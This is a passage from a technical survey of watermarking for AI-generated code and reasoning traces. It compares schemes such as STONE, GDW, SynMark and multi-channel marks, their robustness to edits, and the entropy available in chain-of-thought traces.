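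A key value can help distinguish two tokens only if it gives them different scores, so the designer wants every pair of tokens to differ on as many key values as possible. If the scores are all zeros and ones, each token's row of scores can be treated as a codeword, and a result from coding theory called the Plotkin bound applies. It implies that in a vocabulary of m tokens, at least one pair differs on at most a fraction m/(2(m − 1)) of the key values, which is just over half when m is large.

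The simplex code reaches this bound. It writes the token's number and the key value in binary and counts the positions where both have a 1. The score is 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even. For a large vocabulary, this guarantees a difference of about (1 − λ)/2 between the marked and unmarked averages. In the near-certain choice, the guaranteed difference is only 0.005 because one token's codeword is all zeros, but nearly all other pairs of tokens reach 0.01.

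HeavyWater fills the table with random numbers from a log-normal distribution, which occasionally produces very large values. The sampling rule picks the rival only for the key values where its score exceeds the likely token's by the most. In the near-certain choice, the expected excess is the average of the largest 1% of these differences, multiplied by 0.01. A heavier-tailed distribution makes the largest differences larger, which strengthens the signal. Gumbel-max is the special case where the table's numbers come from the Gumbel distribution and k grows without limit. With those scores, the average excess is exactly the entropy in nats.

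Tsur and colleagues tested both watermarks with Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B on financial questions and code completion. Among the distortion-free schemes, including Gumbel-max and SynthID-Text, HeavyWater had the strongest detection, and SimplexWater did better than the green list. In a code test with Llama2-7B, replacing the green list with one of their schemes raised −log₁₀ p by up to 250% when both used the same rule for deriving random numbers from preceding tokens.

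Both schemes therefore add signal without changing the model's average probabilities, and their detectors need only the text and the key. But most of the experiments generated fresh random numbers for each position from the key and a counter. This avoids the problem of repeated windows, which are common in code, but inserting one token shifts every later position. The results are p-values for 300-token texts, so they can't be compared with detection rates for 57-token programs.

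HeavyWater's p-values also rely on a normal approximation. Tsur and colleagues found it very accurate at 300 tokens, but with heavy-tailed scores it is probably less reliable for short texts and very low false-positive rates.

### Choosing between whole outputs

Some outputs must satisfy a strict format or pass a test, and one wrong token can make them useless. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) is about watermarking such outputs. One general approach is to generate several complete outputs, discard the invalid ones and use the key to choose among the rest. The watermark then can't break an output, because the software has already checked every candidate.

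This can also add signal by combining small choices. Suppose a model can write a database query in eight equally likely ways, through three choices between two tokens. If Gumbel-max marks each choice separately, the expected score reaches the threshold equivalent to z = 4 after about 27 queries on different tasks. If the key instead chooses among the eight complete queries, with one random number for each, about 11 are enough. The detector needs only the key and the complete queries. But the general power bound still applies, so at a 1% false-positive rate no detector can catch more than 8% of such queries when testing them one at a time.

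A single edit to the query would change its random number and erase the evidence. Computing the number from the query's meaning would protect against rewording, and researchers have built sentence-level watermarks for prose this way. In this example, though, all eight queries return the same rows from the database. If the software treats them as having the same meaning, they all get the same random number, and the key can't be used to select one over another.

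## Marks that use the structure of programs

SWEET and the entropy-weighted detectors use the model's probabilities to find free tokens. Software can often use a program's grammar instead to work out, from the code alone, which parts a programmer could have written differently. Some schemes use this information while the model is writing, and others use it to rewrite the finished program.

### Forced and free tokens in one function

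Choi, Gao and Duan (2026), in *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking*, use a short function that tests whether a number is prime:

```python
def check_prime(num_val):
    if num_val <= 1:
        return False
    for i in range(2, num_val):
        if num_val % i == 0:
            return False
    return True
```

If the user asked for a function named `check_prime`, the model would have a real choice at six of the function's 34 tokens. The total is Python's own count, excluding spaces and line breaks, and a language model's count would differ somewhat.

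| Free token | What else could stand there |
|---|---|
| `num_val` in line 1 | `n`, `number` or any other name |
| `if` in line 2 | a comment or a description of the function |
| `<=` in line 2 | `<`, followed by `2` instead of `1` |
| `i` in line 4 | `d`, `divisor` or any other name |
| `num_val` in line 4 | an upper limit based on the square root of the number |
| `num_val` in line 5 | `not`, which begins the equivalent test `not num_val % i` |

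The other 28 tokens follow from the request, the grammar or an earlier choice. Once the parameter is named `num_val`, for example, calling it anything else later would be an error. Longer programs also allow some freedom in the order of statements, since two lines that each set a counter to zero can be swapped. Comments allow the most freedom, and Anthropic lists them among the parts of code that can still carry its watermark.

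Even where a programmer could choose freely among several tokens, a model may be nearly certain to pick one of them, which leaves a sampling watermark almost no signal. Most models would call the loop variable `i`, and few would write `1 >= num_val`, although it is correct. Software that rewrites finished code can use any equivalent form, so low entropy doesn't limit it in the same way. The drawback is that it replaces common programs with rare ones.

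### Marking only names, numbers and comments

In *Marking Code Without Breaking It*, Kim, Park and Han (2025) introduced STONE, a green-list watermark that leaves syntax unmarked. They wanted to fix a problem in SWEET, whose entropy threshold selects some syntax tokens, where a change is especially likely to break the program. When they measured entropy with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, keywords such as `if` and `for` had the highest average of any token type. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, 12.6% of the tokens SWEET selected were syntax.

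*Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals* (Yu, Liu and Li, 2026) found that syntax tokens had lower average entropy than names and values. The two results are compatible because the syntax group also contains brackets, operators and spaces, which are very predictable and lower its average.

Before each token, STONE draws a trial token from the model's unmodified distribution. If the trial token is a syntax token (a keyword, type name, operator, delimiter or space), STONE leaves the probabilities as they are. Otherwise it applies the usual green-list bias. In both cases, it then draws the final token. The detector skips all syntax tokens and applies the usual z-test to the rest. It needs the key, the tokenizer and a list of syntax tokens, but not the model or the prompt, so it ran about 86% faster than the detectors for SWEET and EWD.

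The `check_prime` function shows how much this can help. If every free token adds the same excess score, the expected z is proportional to the number of free tokens counted divided by the square root of all tokens counted. Counting all 34 tokens gives 6/√34, or 1.03. STONE counts only the 11 names and numbers, four of which are free, and gets 4/√11, or 1.21. Counting only the six free tokens, if a detector could identify them, would give √6, or 2.45. Token type is a rough guide to which tokens are free because it excludes brackets but keeps the later uses of a name, which are just as forced.

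Kim and colleagues tested STONE with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B at a temperature of 1, with δ = 1 on MBPP+ and 0.5 on the other benchmarks. The table lists the share of problems solved, then the AUROC for distinguishing watermarked code from human-written code.

| Benchmark | Green list, plain count | EWD | SWEET | STONE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 49.9% / 0.831 | 49.9% / 0.965 | 50.2% / 0.867 | 57.1% / 0.982 |
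| HumanEval+ | 57.3% / 0.523 | 57.3% / 0.730 | 57.4% / 0.710 | 58.7% / 0.777 |
| HumanEval in C++ | 57.6% / 0.621 | 57.6% / 0.681 | 58.4% / 0.641 | 62.2% / 0.729 |
| HumanEval in Java | 38.7% / 0.546 | 38.7% / 0.646 | 41.3% / 0.580 | 44.5% / 0.721 |

STONE leads in every row, but a detector with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.8 misses many marked programs at a low false-positive rate. Choi and colleagues reran STONE on HumanEval+ with a smaller Qwen model, after correcting what they describe as three errors in the published code, one of which had kept the green list the same at every position. With a much stronger bias, δ = 2, the AUROC was 0.869, but the detector caught only 42.8% of marked programs at a 1% false-positive rate. With δ = 0.5, the AUROC was about 0.64.

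They also removed the trial draw. STONE draws the final token separately from the trial, so a name can appear at a position that received no bias, and the detector still counts it.

### Checking the grammar at every step

Yu and colleagues' scheme, GDW, also marks syntax, but more gently. At each step it applies three filters to the vocabulary. The first is the usual green list. The second uses a parser to find the tokens that could continue the program without a syntax error. The third uses a fixed list to separate syntax from content, which includes names and literal values. GDW then adds δ to the logits of green, grammatical syntax tokens and 2δ to those of green, grammatical content tokens.

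The parser has to allow for unfinished words. If the program so far ends in `return`, that may be the complete keyword, or the next token may extend it into a name such as `return_value`, so the software keeps the candidate tokens for both cases.

The detector uses the same weighted test as EWD, but gives content tokens a weight of 2 and syntax tokens a weight of 1. These weights come from the fixed list, so the detector needs no model.

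A grammar check prevents syntax errors but not wrong programs, since `num_val + i` is as grammatical as `num_val % i`. GDW's double bias can also fall on forced tokens, because GDW treats later uses of a variable name as content. Suppose the correct name has a probability of 99.9% and is red, while its only rival is green. With δ = 2, GDW adds 4 to the rival's logit, so the wrong name appears 5.2% of the time, compared with 0.7% under the ordinary green list.

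Yu and colleagues varied the strength of each scheme's watermark and plotted detection against the share of problems solved. They averaged the F1 score, nominally at a 1% false-positive rate, over the range of solve rates that all the schemes covered. GDW had the highest average in every setting. On HumanEval with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and ordinary sampling, it scored 0.811, compared with 0.784 for SWEET, 0.745 for the plain green list and 0.666 for STONE. With beam search, which tracks several likely continuations at once, GDW's lead over the plain green list was smaller, with scores of 0.847 and 0.832. The parser and other steps slowed generation by 14%.

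These averages are a poor guide to performance at the settings a provider would choose. In the sampling test, the share of problems solved ranged from 7.9% to 39.0%, so some of the watermarks were strong enough to ruin most programs. The paper's lowest F1 scores cluster around 0.667, which a detector would get by flagging every text when half are marked. A detector held to 1% false positives would score close to zero on a very weak mark, so the paper's detector may have exceeded that limit at some settings.

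STONE ranks first in its designers' tests but near the bottom in those by Yu and colleagues, who used different models and a temperature of 0.1. Results vary as widely for CodeIP, an earlier scheme that predicts the grammatical type of the next token. Kim and colleagues found that the model solved only 1.8% of HumanEval+ problems with CodeIP. Yu and colleagues ranked CodeIP just behind GDW on the HumanEval test above, but they had to rebuild it because key training code was not public.

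### Hiding a message in the sampling

STONE and GDW test for one key and carry no further message. A multi-bit watermark also encodes a number, which could identify the model version or the user account. *SYNMARK* (Xu, Liu and Yin, 2026) hides an eight-bit message, enough for 256 values, while the model writes.

The software splits the message into four two-bit blocks. Before the model generates each token, a small trained network assigns the program so far to one of four states. The key links each state to a block. The block's value and the key select about nine sixteenths of the vocabulary, and the software adds a bias of 4 to the scores of those tokens. If the model's top choice is a syntax token outside that set, the software may reduce the bias so that no token in the set scores higher than the top choice.

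To read the message, the detector recomputes the states, tallies which block values each token supports and picks the best-supported value for each block. A second trained network gives less weight to unreliable tokens. Most earlier schemes derive the block from the few preceding tokens, so renaming a variable makes the detector assign the tokens after it to the wrong blocks. Xu and colleagues trained their network on pairs of equivalent programs so that its state would tend to stay the same after such a change.

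The table shows their results on HumanEval, where a guess would get 50% of the bits right.

| Model | Bits recovered | Solved, marked | Solved, unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCoder-1.5B | 80.3% | 37.0% | 40.2% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 88.5% | 19.7% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 87.0% | 27.0% | 34.8% |

The four competing multi-bit schemes in the test reduced accuracy far more. CodeLlama solved no more than 8.5% of the problems with any of them. But if bit errors were independent, all eight bits of a SynMark message would be right in only about 17% to 38% of programs, depending on the model. The experiment also assumed that every program carried a message, so it did not measure a false-positive rate.

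### Rewriting the finished program

A provider can instead let the model write code normally, then mark it by choosing among equivalent forms. This works on code from any model.

ACW, as Choi and colleagues describe it, marks code by applying 45 refactoring rules that have no further effect when applied a second time. The detector applies the rules again and treats the code as marked if nothing changes. The mark carries no message. By this description, code that a programmer had run through the same refactoring tool would also appear to be marked.

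*Towards Code Watermarking with Dual-Channel Transformations* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced SrcMarker, which hides a short string of bits in each function. The software parses the function into a syntax tree. A neural network takes the code and the bits as input and selects a new variable name and a combination of rewrites. The software applies these changes using fixed rules, and a trained decoder recovers the bits from the result. Ten kinds of rewriting allow up to 4,096 combinations in theory, but a function without loops has fewer because the loop rules don't apply to it. The system works on C, C++, Java and JavaScript.

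Such a system is awkward to train because rewriting code is a discrete step, which gives the network no gradient to learn from. Yang and colleagues added a second network that predicts the representation of the rewritten code that the decoder will receive, and trained the system by passing gradients through that prediction.

Choi and colleagues' own scheme needs no training. A variable name carries two bits through its use of one of four styles (`num_val`, `numVal`, `NumVal` or `NUM_VAL`). Each of eight pairs of equivalent forms, such as `a < b` and `b > a`, carries one bit. In their example, the marked version of `check_prime` uses `NumVal`, `1 >= NumVal` and `0 == NumVal % i`.

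The message is a four-character model name such as "gpt4", which takes 24 bits. The software adds at least eight check bits and puts the program into a standard form, so that it always finds the same places for bits in the same order. It lengthens single-word names, so `n` may become `n_count`. It then uses the key to assign each place to one of the 32 bits. A long file has several places for each bit, all carrying the same value. The detector reads them, takes a majority vote for each bit and treats ties as missing. The check bits can usually restore up to three missing bits.

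The table shows the designers' own comparison on 250 short Python files, which averaged about 42 lines. They had to rebuild SrcMarker for Python.

| Scheme | Message | Detected, unedited | Detected after two renamed variables | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACW | none | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SrcMarker, rebuilt | 4 bits | 89.8% | 24.5% | 6.25% |
| Multi-channel | 24 bits | 100% | 98.4% | 0% |

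SrcMarker's false-positive rate is what chance predicts, because a random four-bit string matches a given one with probability 1/16. The same reasoning gives the 24-bit scheme a rate of one in 17 million. This figure assumes that unmarked code yields evenly random bits, but Python programmers strongly prefer some forms, such as snake_case names like `num_val`. Choi and colleagues found no false detections in 1,750 unmarked files, which rules out a rate above about 0.2%.

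They also report that every marked file still parses, but a file that parses can still give different results from the original. In Python, `a + b` and `b + a` are equal for numbers but not for text, because `+` joins strings in order. Swapping them is safe only if the software can establish that the variables hold numbers.

*MATRIX* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines names with equivalent forms and an error-correcting code. It detected 99.2% of marks on average and could mark two to six times as many programs as ACW. At most 0.14% of programs stopped working after being marked. *CLASP* (2025) instead has a language model choose suitable rewriting rules for each bit, which avoids training a special network.

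### Having a model rephrase the code

A second model can also rewrite the code while applying an ordinary sampling watermark. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, tested this on HumanEval and MBPP. They gave open models the correct solutions to rephrase, restored the function name the tests expected, and measured how many programs still passed. Gumbel-max gave the best balance of the schemes they tried.

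The table shows the share of programs that passed, then power among those programs at a false-positive rate of one in a thousand.

| Rephrasing model | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 1.2 | Temperature 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 59% / 1% | 44% / 7% | 16% / 29% |
| Llama 3B | 81% / 1% | 73% / 5% | 53% / 13% |
| Llama 8B | 92% / 3% | 89% / 11% | 71% / 29% |
| Llama 70B | 92% / 0% | 92% / 0% | 90% / 0% |

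The largest model's programs still worked but carried almost no detectable mark, even at a high temperature, because the model put too much probability on one token at each step. The 8B model did better overall, but the detector still missed most of its working programs.

With the 1B model at a temperature of 1.4, the detector caught 72% of all outputs but only 29% of the programs that worked. Failed programs often trailed off into repeated code or text, which raised the overall detection rate. A developer who discards broken code would see the 29% rate.

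In one example, the 8B model rephrased a test for non-prime numbers. It changed `number` to `n` and `verdict` to `result` but kept the same algorithm. The p-value was about 0.003, too high to meet the 0.001 threshold.

### How well the marks survive editing

People who edit a program later can revise the free choices its author made, and so can automatic formatters and refactoring tools. Ordinary maintenance therefore tends to change the tokens that carry a watermark.

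*CODE ACROSTIC* (2025) reports that deleting comments sharply reduces detection by both SWEET and EWD on HumanEval, so comments must have held much of the watermark evidence. *MCGMark* (2024) describes a scheme that leaves names, values and comments unmarked because they are easy to change. This protects the mark from simple edits but gives up most of the free tokens in a function like `check_prime`.

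An early study of the problem, *Is The Watermarking Of LLM-Generated Code Robust?* (2024), concluded that realistic changes to Python programs easily spoil detection. Later researchers have mostly tested fixed lists of edits:

| Scheme | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| STONE, power at 1% false positives | 42.8% | 39.5–40.6% |
| GDW, average F1 score | 0.869 | 0.704–0.839 |
| SynMark on OpenCoder, bits recovered | 80.3% | 77.6% after renaming, 64.2% after restructuring |
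| Multi-channel, short files | 100% | 98.4% with four variables renamed, 1.6% with eight |

STONE's score barely changed, but it started from a lower score. GDW's lowest score is close to 0.667, which a detector would get by flagging everything. SynMark was tested on the same kinds of edit it was trained on, so unfamiliar edits could do more damage. The multi-channel scheme works better on longer code, because each bit is decided by a vote across more places. In files averaging about 460 lines, it survived the renaming of 32 variables every time. Reformatting has no effect on it, because it reads the syntax tree and ignores spacing and comments.

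No transformation-based mark has done well when another language model rewrites the whole program. Choi and colleagues tested their marks against five models, and at most 1.6% survived rewriting by any of the four strongest. They also prove that such a mark can't survive if the rewriter's output depends only on what the program does. The marked program and its original behave identically, so any given output is equally likely for both and can't contain the message. The output of real models also depends on the wording of the code, which leaves some room for a mark to survive. The survival rate was 32.8% with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model that often kept the original names.

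In *RoCoMark*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a four-bit mark against programs that language models had rewritten. After rewriting by five models, the detector recovered 75.3% of the bits on average, and its AUROC was 0.742. That is well above chance, but far from enough to accuse someone over a single function. More than 99.7% of the marked programs still worked.

Few of these tests include an attacker who knows how the scheme works and targets it. Kim and colleagues describe such attacks as an open problem for STONE.

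### Snippets, files and repositories

A single short function rarely contains enough evidence to identify its source. `check_prime` has about four places where the multi-channel scheme could embed its mark, but the scheme needs room for 32 bits. A four-bit mark fits in a function, but one unmarked function in 16 would match it perfectly by chance.

Whole files are more promising. In the multi-channel tests, a file of about 40 lines was long enough to hold a model's name, and the detector read the name correctly in every unedited file. All the files that GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 wrote for those tests were long enough. GPT-4.1's files averaged 109 lines and Llama 4's averaged 59. Longer files generally kept their marks better under editing.

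In a repository, a detector can combine weak evidence from many functions. If each function carries the same four-bit mark and 75.3% of the bits survive, as in the RoCoMark tests, about 16 functions give an expected z-score of 4. This assumes that unmarked code matches half the bits. But Choi and colleagues found that their rebuilt SrcMarker decoder favoured certain messages, one of which appeared in 27.6% of unmarked short files. Combining more functions would strengthen such a bias along with any real signal.

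Repositories also mix code from several people and models, so a mark in one file is not evidence about other files. Software that adds marks after generation can also mark code that a person wrote. Such a mark shows that the code passed through the key holder's marking service, but only the provider's records can show whether a model wrote it.

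## How much entropy a chain-of-thought trace holds

A chain-of-thought trace is often many times longer than the program or solution that follows it. It is also less constrained, because the model can try one approach, question it, check a special case and start again, whereas a solution needs the right symbols in the right order. The trace may therefore provide the free choices that a watermark needs and the finished answer lacks. The number of these choices depends on the trace's entropy, which researchers have measured mainly to improve how models reason.

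### Which tokens are free

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, gave Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students. They sampled at a temperature of 1 and computed the entropy of more than a million tokens. Entropy was below 0.01 nats for 50.64% of the tokens, which were at least about as predictable as the "4" after "2 + 2 =". It was above 0.672 nats for 20% of them, and that threshold is roughly the entropy of a choice between two words with probabilities of 60% and 40%.

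The researchers then ranked tokens that appeared more than 100 times by their average entropy. Many of the highest-ranked tokens connect one step of reasoning to the next, such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "because", or introduce an assumption, such as "suppose" and "define". Word endings, fragments of source code and parts of mathematical expressions ranked lowest. The calculations inside a trace therefore leave the model about as little choice as those in a finished solution, and most of the freedom is in the words between them. Entropy is a property of the position in the text rather than of the word, so "wait" ranks high because the model often had good alternatives where it wrote "wait".

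Other models show the same pattern. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses 45.9 million tokens from three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which learned to reason by imitating the larger DeepSeek-R1. The 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy. The words that contributed most were again mainly transitions, such as "wait" and "but". *HTPO* (2026) describes the same division in Qwen3-8B's answers to a different set of mathematics problems.

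Estimates of the average vary more. *Shorthand for Thought* (2026) measured the entropy of 22.9 million tokens from QwQ-32B, another Alibaba reasoning model. Tokens that continued a frequently repeated phrase averaged about 1.0 bit (0.7 nats), and tokens outside such phrases averaged about 1.3 bits (0.9 nats). Both are several times the minimum average that the Qwen3-8B figures imply.

The same paper also scored QwQ's traces with a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The traces were less predictable overall under this model, but largely the same tokens were free under both models, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.84. A related model can therefore probably set the weights for traces, as one does for prose in TextSeal. The two models use tokenizers from the same family, and an unrelated model's scores might match less closely.

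### An entropy budget

The Qwen3-8B figures give a minimum for the watermark signal. The freest fifth of the tokens contribute at least 0.2 × 0.672 = 0.134 nats per token of the whole trace, even if all the others contribute nothing. Under Gumbel-max, the expected excess score is at least 0.645 times the entropy, which gives 0.087 per token. Over T tokens, the expected z is then at least

0.087 × √T,

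which reaches 4 at about 2,100 tokens. A trace of 10,000 tokens has an expected z of at least 8.7, which corresponds to a p-value of around 10⁻¹⁷.

Suppose a final solution has 50 tokens with an average entropy of 0.05 nats per token, slightly less than that of the near-certain choice. Its guaranteed z is 0.2. Even the most favourable distribution would give an expected z of only 0.35, because the excess score never exceeds the entropy. The guaranteed z of the 10,000-token trace is 38 times as high, with a factor of 14 due to its greater length and a factor of 2.7 due to its higher entropy per token.

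Entropy weighting could considerably shorten the trace needed for detection. A detector that could identify the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy and count only those would need at most 85 of them, or a trace of about 430 tokens.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The model samples at a temperature of 1 from its full distribution, without top-p.
- The scores of different tokens are independent, and few windows repeat. If the detector discarded 30% of the tokens as repeats and the rest had the same average entropy, it would need about 3,000 tokens instead of 2,100.
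- The trace is typical. Catching nearly all traces, and not just about half, would take around 5,000 tokens.

An excerpt from the end of a response may have less entropy than the average. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures how much choice a model has by its branching factor, the exponential of its average entropy per token. A branching factor of 2 is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens every time. The minimum of 0.134 nats for Qwen3-8B corresponds to a branching factor of 1.14. The branching factor typically falls as a response gets longer, because each step narrows the options for later ones. A long chain of thought therefore puts the answer where the model has the least choice, which makes a watermark harder to detect for anyone who has only the answer to test.

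### What detectors find in single traces

Sander and colleagues tested watermarks on real traces while studying whether a student model inherits them from its teacher. The teacher, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, attempted 5,000 problems from OpenR1-Math-220k, a public mathematics collection, once under each scheme. The researchers sampled at temperature 1 and top-p 0.95, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per response. They kept only complete, correct responses without repetitive loops, between 40% and 48% of the total. The table gives the average length of the kept traces and the strength of the watermark in individual traces.

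| Scheme | Average tokens | Mean −log₁₀ p | Median −log₁₀ p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | about 2,400 | 14.9 | 9.1 |
| SynthID-Text, 10 rounds | 3,300–3,500 | 14.4 | 12.1 |
| TextSeal, entropy-weighted | 3,300–3,500 | 33.2 | 27.5 |
| No watermark | 3,300–3,500 | 0.39 | 0.25 |

All three watermarks are easy to detect in a typical trace. With Gumbel-max, the median p-value is below one in a billion. The unmarked traces have scores close to the mean of 0.43 and median of 0.30 expected from random p-values.

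The results also agree well with the budget. For a Gumbel-max trace of 2,400 tokens, the budget guarantees an expected z of about 4.2, or a −log₁₀ p of 4.7. The measured median −log₁₀ p is 9.1. If the median trace was about as long as the average one, its excess score was about 0.13 per token, so its entropy was between 0.13 and 0.20 nats per token. This range is close to the Qwen3-8B minimum and far from the figures for QwQ-32B. At 0.7 nats per token, a trace of this length would have a −log₁₀ p above 80.

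Gumbel-max and SynthID-Text can't be ranked from this table. Their means are nearly equal, which favours Gumbel-max because its traces are shorter. The medians favour SynthID-Text but are almost the same per token. Gumbel-max traces are shorter because the scheme fell into loops more often, and the filter removed those long, repetitive responses. TextSeal's median is more than twice SynthID-Text's at a similar length. The two schemes differ in more than weighting, but weighting should give a large gain when a fifth of the tokens hold most of the entropy.

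Watermarks are much harder to detect in short traces. Sander and colleagues also applied TextSeal to GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, at a temperature of 0.7. The model answered everyday questions in five languages, using 50 to 150 words for each answer. At a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, the detector found 63.3% of the watermarked responses.

| Language | Average trace tokens | Average answer tokens | Detected |
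|---|---|---|---|
| English | 168 | 124 | 53.6% |
| Arabic | 296 | 161 | 83.3% |
| Chinese | 224 | 144 | 79.5% |
| Hindi | 293 | 166 | 59.0% |
| Japanese | 294 | 181 | 51.0% |
| All | 240 | 150 | 63.3% |

Length appears to explain most of the difference from the mathematics traces. The median −log₁₀ p here was 3.7. If the detector read both the trace and the answer, that is about 9.5 per thousand tokens, compared with about 8 for TextSeal on mathematics. The mathematics traces were much longer but did not carry more signal per token. Entropy still matters at a given length. Arabic and Hindi responses were almost equally long, yet their detection rates differed by 24 percentage points. Sander and colleagues attribute the strong Arabic and Chinese results to higher entropy per token and the weak Japanese result to lower entropy.

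Embedding a multi-bit message is more demanding than a yes-or-no test, and there is less evidence on how well it works in reasoning traces. *SIMPLEMARK* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that embeds a short message by favouring one target token at each step. The key and the message select the target from the 53 most likely tokens. In one version, the software raises the target's probability by up to 5 percentage points, but never by more than a factor of 1,500. On traces from Qwen3.5-9B at a temperature of 0.6, the factor limit applied to about 91% of tokens, because the target's original probability was below about 1 in 30,000.

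The 91% shows how rarely this scheme gets to use its full 5 points in a trace. It doesn't measure how many tokens were forced, because even when the model is choosing freely between two words, the other 51 possible targets may all be very unlikely. Kim and colleagues measured how often they could recover the message on news text at a temperature of 1, mostly in 300-token passages. On reasoning tasks they measured answer accuracy, so their recovery rates can't be applied to traces sampled at a temperature of 0.6.

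### Correct traces and short traces

People who collect traces for training usually keep the correct ones, as Sander and colleagues did, so it matters whether correct traces have less entropy. The evidence is mixed. *ERR+* (2026) tracked the running average of entropy through attempts at the 2024 AIME problems and found that it fell steadily in correct traces after an initial period of exploration, but stayed high in incorrect ones. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) had Qwen3-14B attempt each 2025 AIME problem 512 times and found that average entropy did not separate good responses from poor ones.

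The difference may come from how the responses were grouped. *ERR+* pooled attempts from the whole exam, so its correct traces probably include more attempts at easy problems, where entropy would be lower throughout. Either way, the filtered mathematics traces above were all supposed to be correct and still carried a strong watermark. Filtering weakens the watermark less here than in programs, where one unlikely token can make a test fail, because a model that writes "but" instead of "however" can still reach the right answer.

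Some methods of selecting training data favour high-entropy traces. Li and colleagues score each trace by summing the entropy of its highest-entropy 0.5% of tokens. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on different fifths of a mathematics dataset and averaged its accuracy over seven benchmarks. The highest-scoring fifth gave 31.3%, close to the full dataset's 31.8%, while a random fifth gave 23.9% and the lowest-scoring fifth 11.8%. Selecting watermarked traces this way would tend to keep those with the most room for a watermark, partly because a sum favours long traces.

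Shortening a model's reasoning reduces the entropy available for a watermark. Guan and colleagues found that a burst of transition words often means that a model is stuck repeating itself after it has already found the answer. Their method detects a rise in recent entropy relative to the trace's average, then ends the reasoning and prompts the model for the answer. This saves computing time and can improve accuracy, but it cuts the trace off where high-entropy tokens are most common. A provider that trained its model to reason concisely would lose watermark evidence in the same way.

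### Entropy loss under reinforcement learning

Training could leave much less entropy than these examples suggest. Many reasoning models go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely. If a successful attempt used the token that was already most likely, the update raises that token's probability further and narrows the distribution. The model then chooses such tokens even more often in its next attempts. When this loop runs too far, the result is called entropy collapse.

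Several groups have seen entropy fall during training. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that it often fell rapidly in preliminary runs. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies three factors that affect how entropy changes: the limit on how far one update can move a token's probability, the number of updates made from the same batch of attempts, and the variety of the training problems.

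*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that, in one run, the average entropy of a search agent, a model that looks up information with tools, fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. The length needed for detection grows with the inverse square of the entropy, so this fall makes it about seven times longer. If the figures are in nats, the Gumbel-max bound for z = 4 rises from about 1,100 tokens to about 7,900. An agent that writes tens of thousands of tokens would still pass the threshold, but a trace of 2,000 tokens might not.

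Developers want to prevent entropy collapse regardless of watermarking, because a model that stops exploring also stops finding better solutions. The Skywork team added a term to the training objective that rewards entropy, and test performance improved. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes training research agents that take more than 75 turns with their tools, where one early choice can determine the whole search. When entropy dropped sharply before the agent had reached its potential, the trainers went back to an earlier checkpoint and resumed with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate.

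Entropy can also rise during this kind of training. *UloRL* (2025) traces the collapse to repeated training on tokens that the model already predicts almost perfectly. Entropy gradually fell when training included every token, but it rose in all three models tested when training left out such tokens in successful attempts, using a probability cutoff of 0.99.

Wang and colleagues found that the free tokens stay in mostly the same positions after training. They trained the Qwen3-14B base model for 1,360 steps and compared the positions in the top fifth by entropy before and after. The overlap was 86.7%, compared with the 20% expected by chance. A detector could therefore use the base model to guess where the free tokens are. But the overlap doesn't measure how much entropy those positions still have. Wang and colleagues report that training mainly changed the entropy of the high-entropy tokens,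 which are the ones a watermark depends on.

Like reinforcement learning for reasoning, alignment tuning narrows a model's choices. *LLM Probability Concentration* found that this tuning, which makes a model helpful and well behaved, typically divides the branching factor by two to five, lowering entropy by 0.7 to 1.6 nats per token. The Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek distillation figures come from finished models, so they already include any such loss.

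Newer or larger models may have lost more entropy. Sander and colleagues note that modern reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning already have collapsed entropy, and that nobody has yet measured the effect across model families. The teacher model in their mathematics test learned by imitation, without reinforcement learning, so it may have kept more entropy than those models. All the trace measurements above come from open models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters. For Claude, GPT or Gemini, the entropy available for a watermark could be several times higher or lower, and outsiders can't calculate it without the models' probabilities.

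### Cold sampling and hidden traces

The budget assumes a temperature of 1, but reasoning models are commonly run at 0.6, the setting that Li and colleagues and Kim and colleagues used to evaluate theirs. How much entropy is lost at 0.6 depends on the shape of each distribution. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, the entropy falls only from 0.67 to 0.64 nats. If one token has 84% and four others have 4% each, it falls from 0.66 to 0.15 nats. A count of tokens above 0.672 nats doesn't show the shape of their distributions, so the Qwen3-8B figures don't determine the budget at 0.6.

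Users who care about accuracy have some reason not to sample at too low a temperature. Wang and colleagues varied the temperature separately for tokens with entropy above and below 0.672 nats. Lowering it for the high-entropy tokens reduced AIME scores much more than lowering it for the rest. Lowering the temperature for all tokens to weaken the watermark would therefore also weaken the reasoning, at least on problems as hard as these. The loss in accuracy may be small on easy problems.

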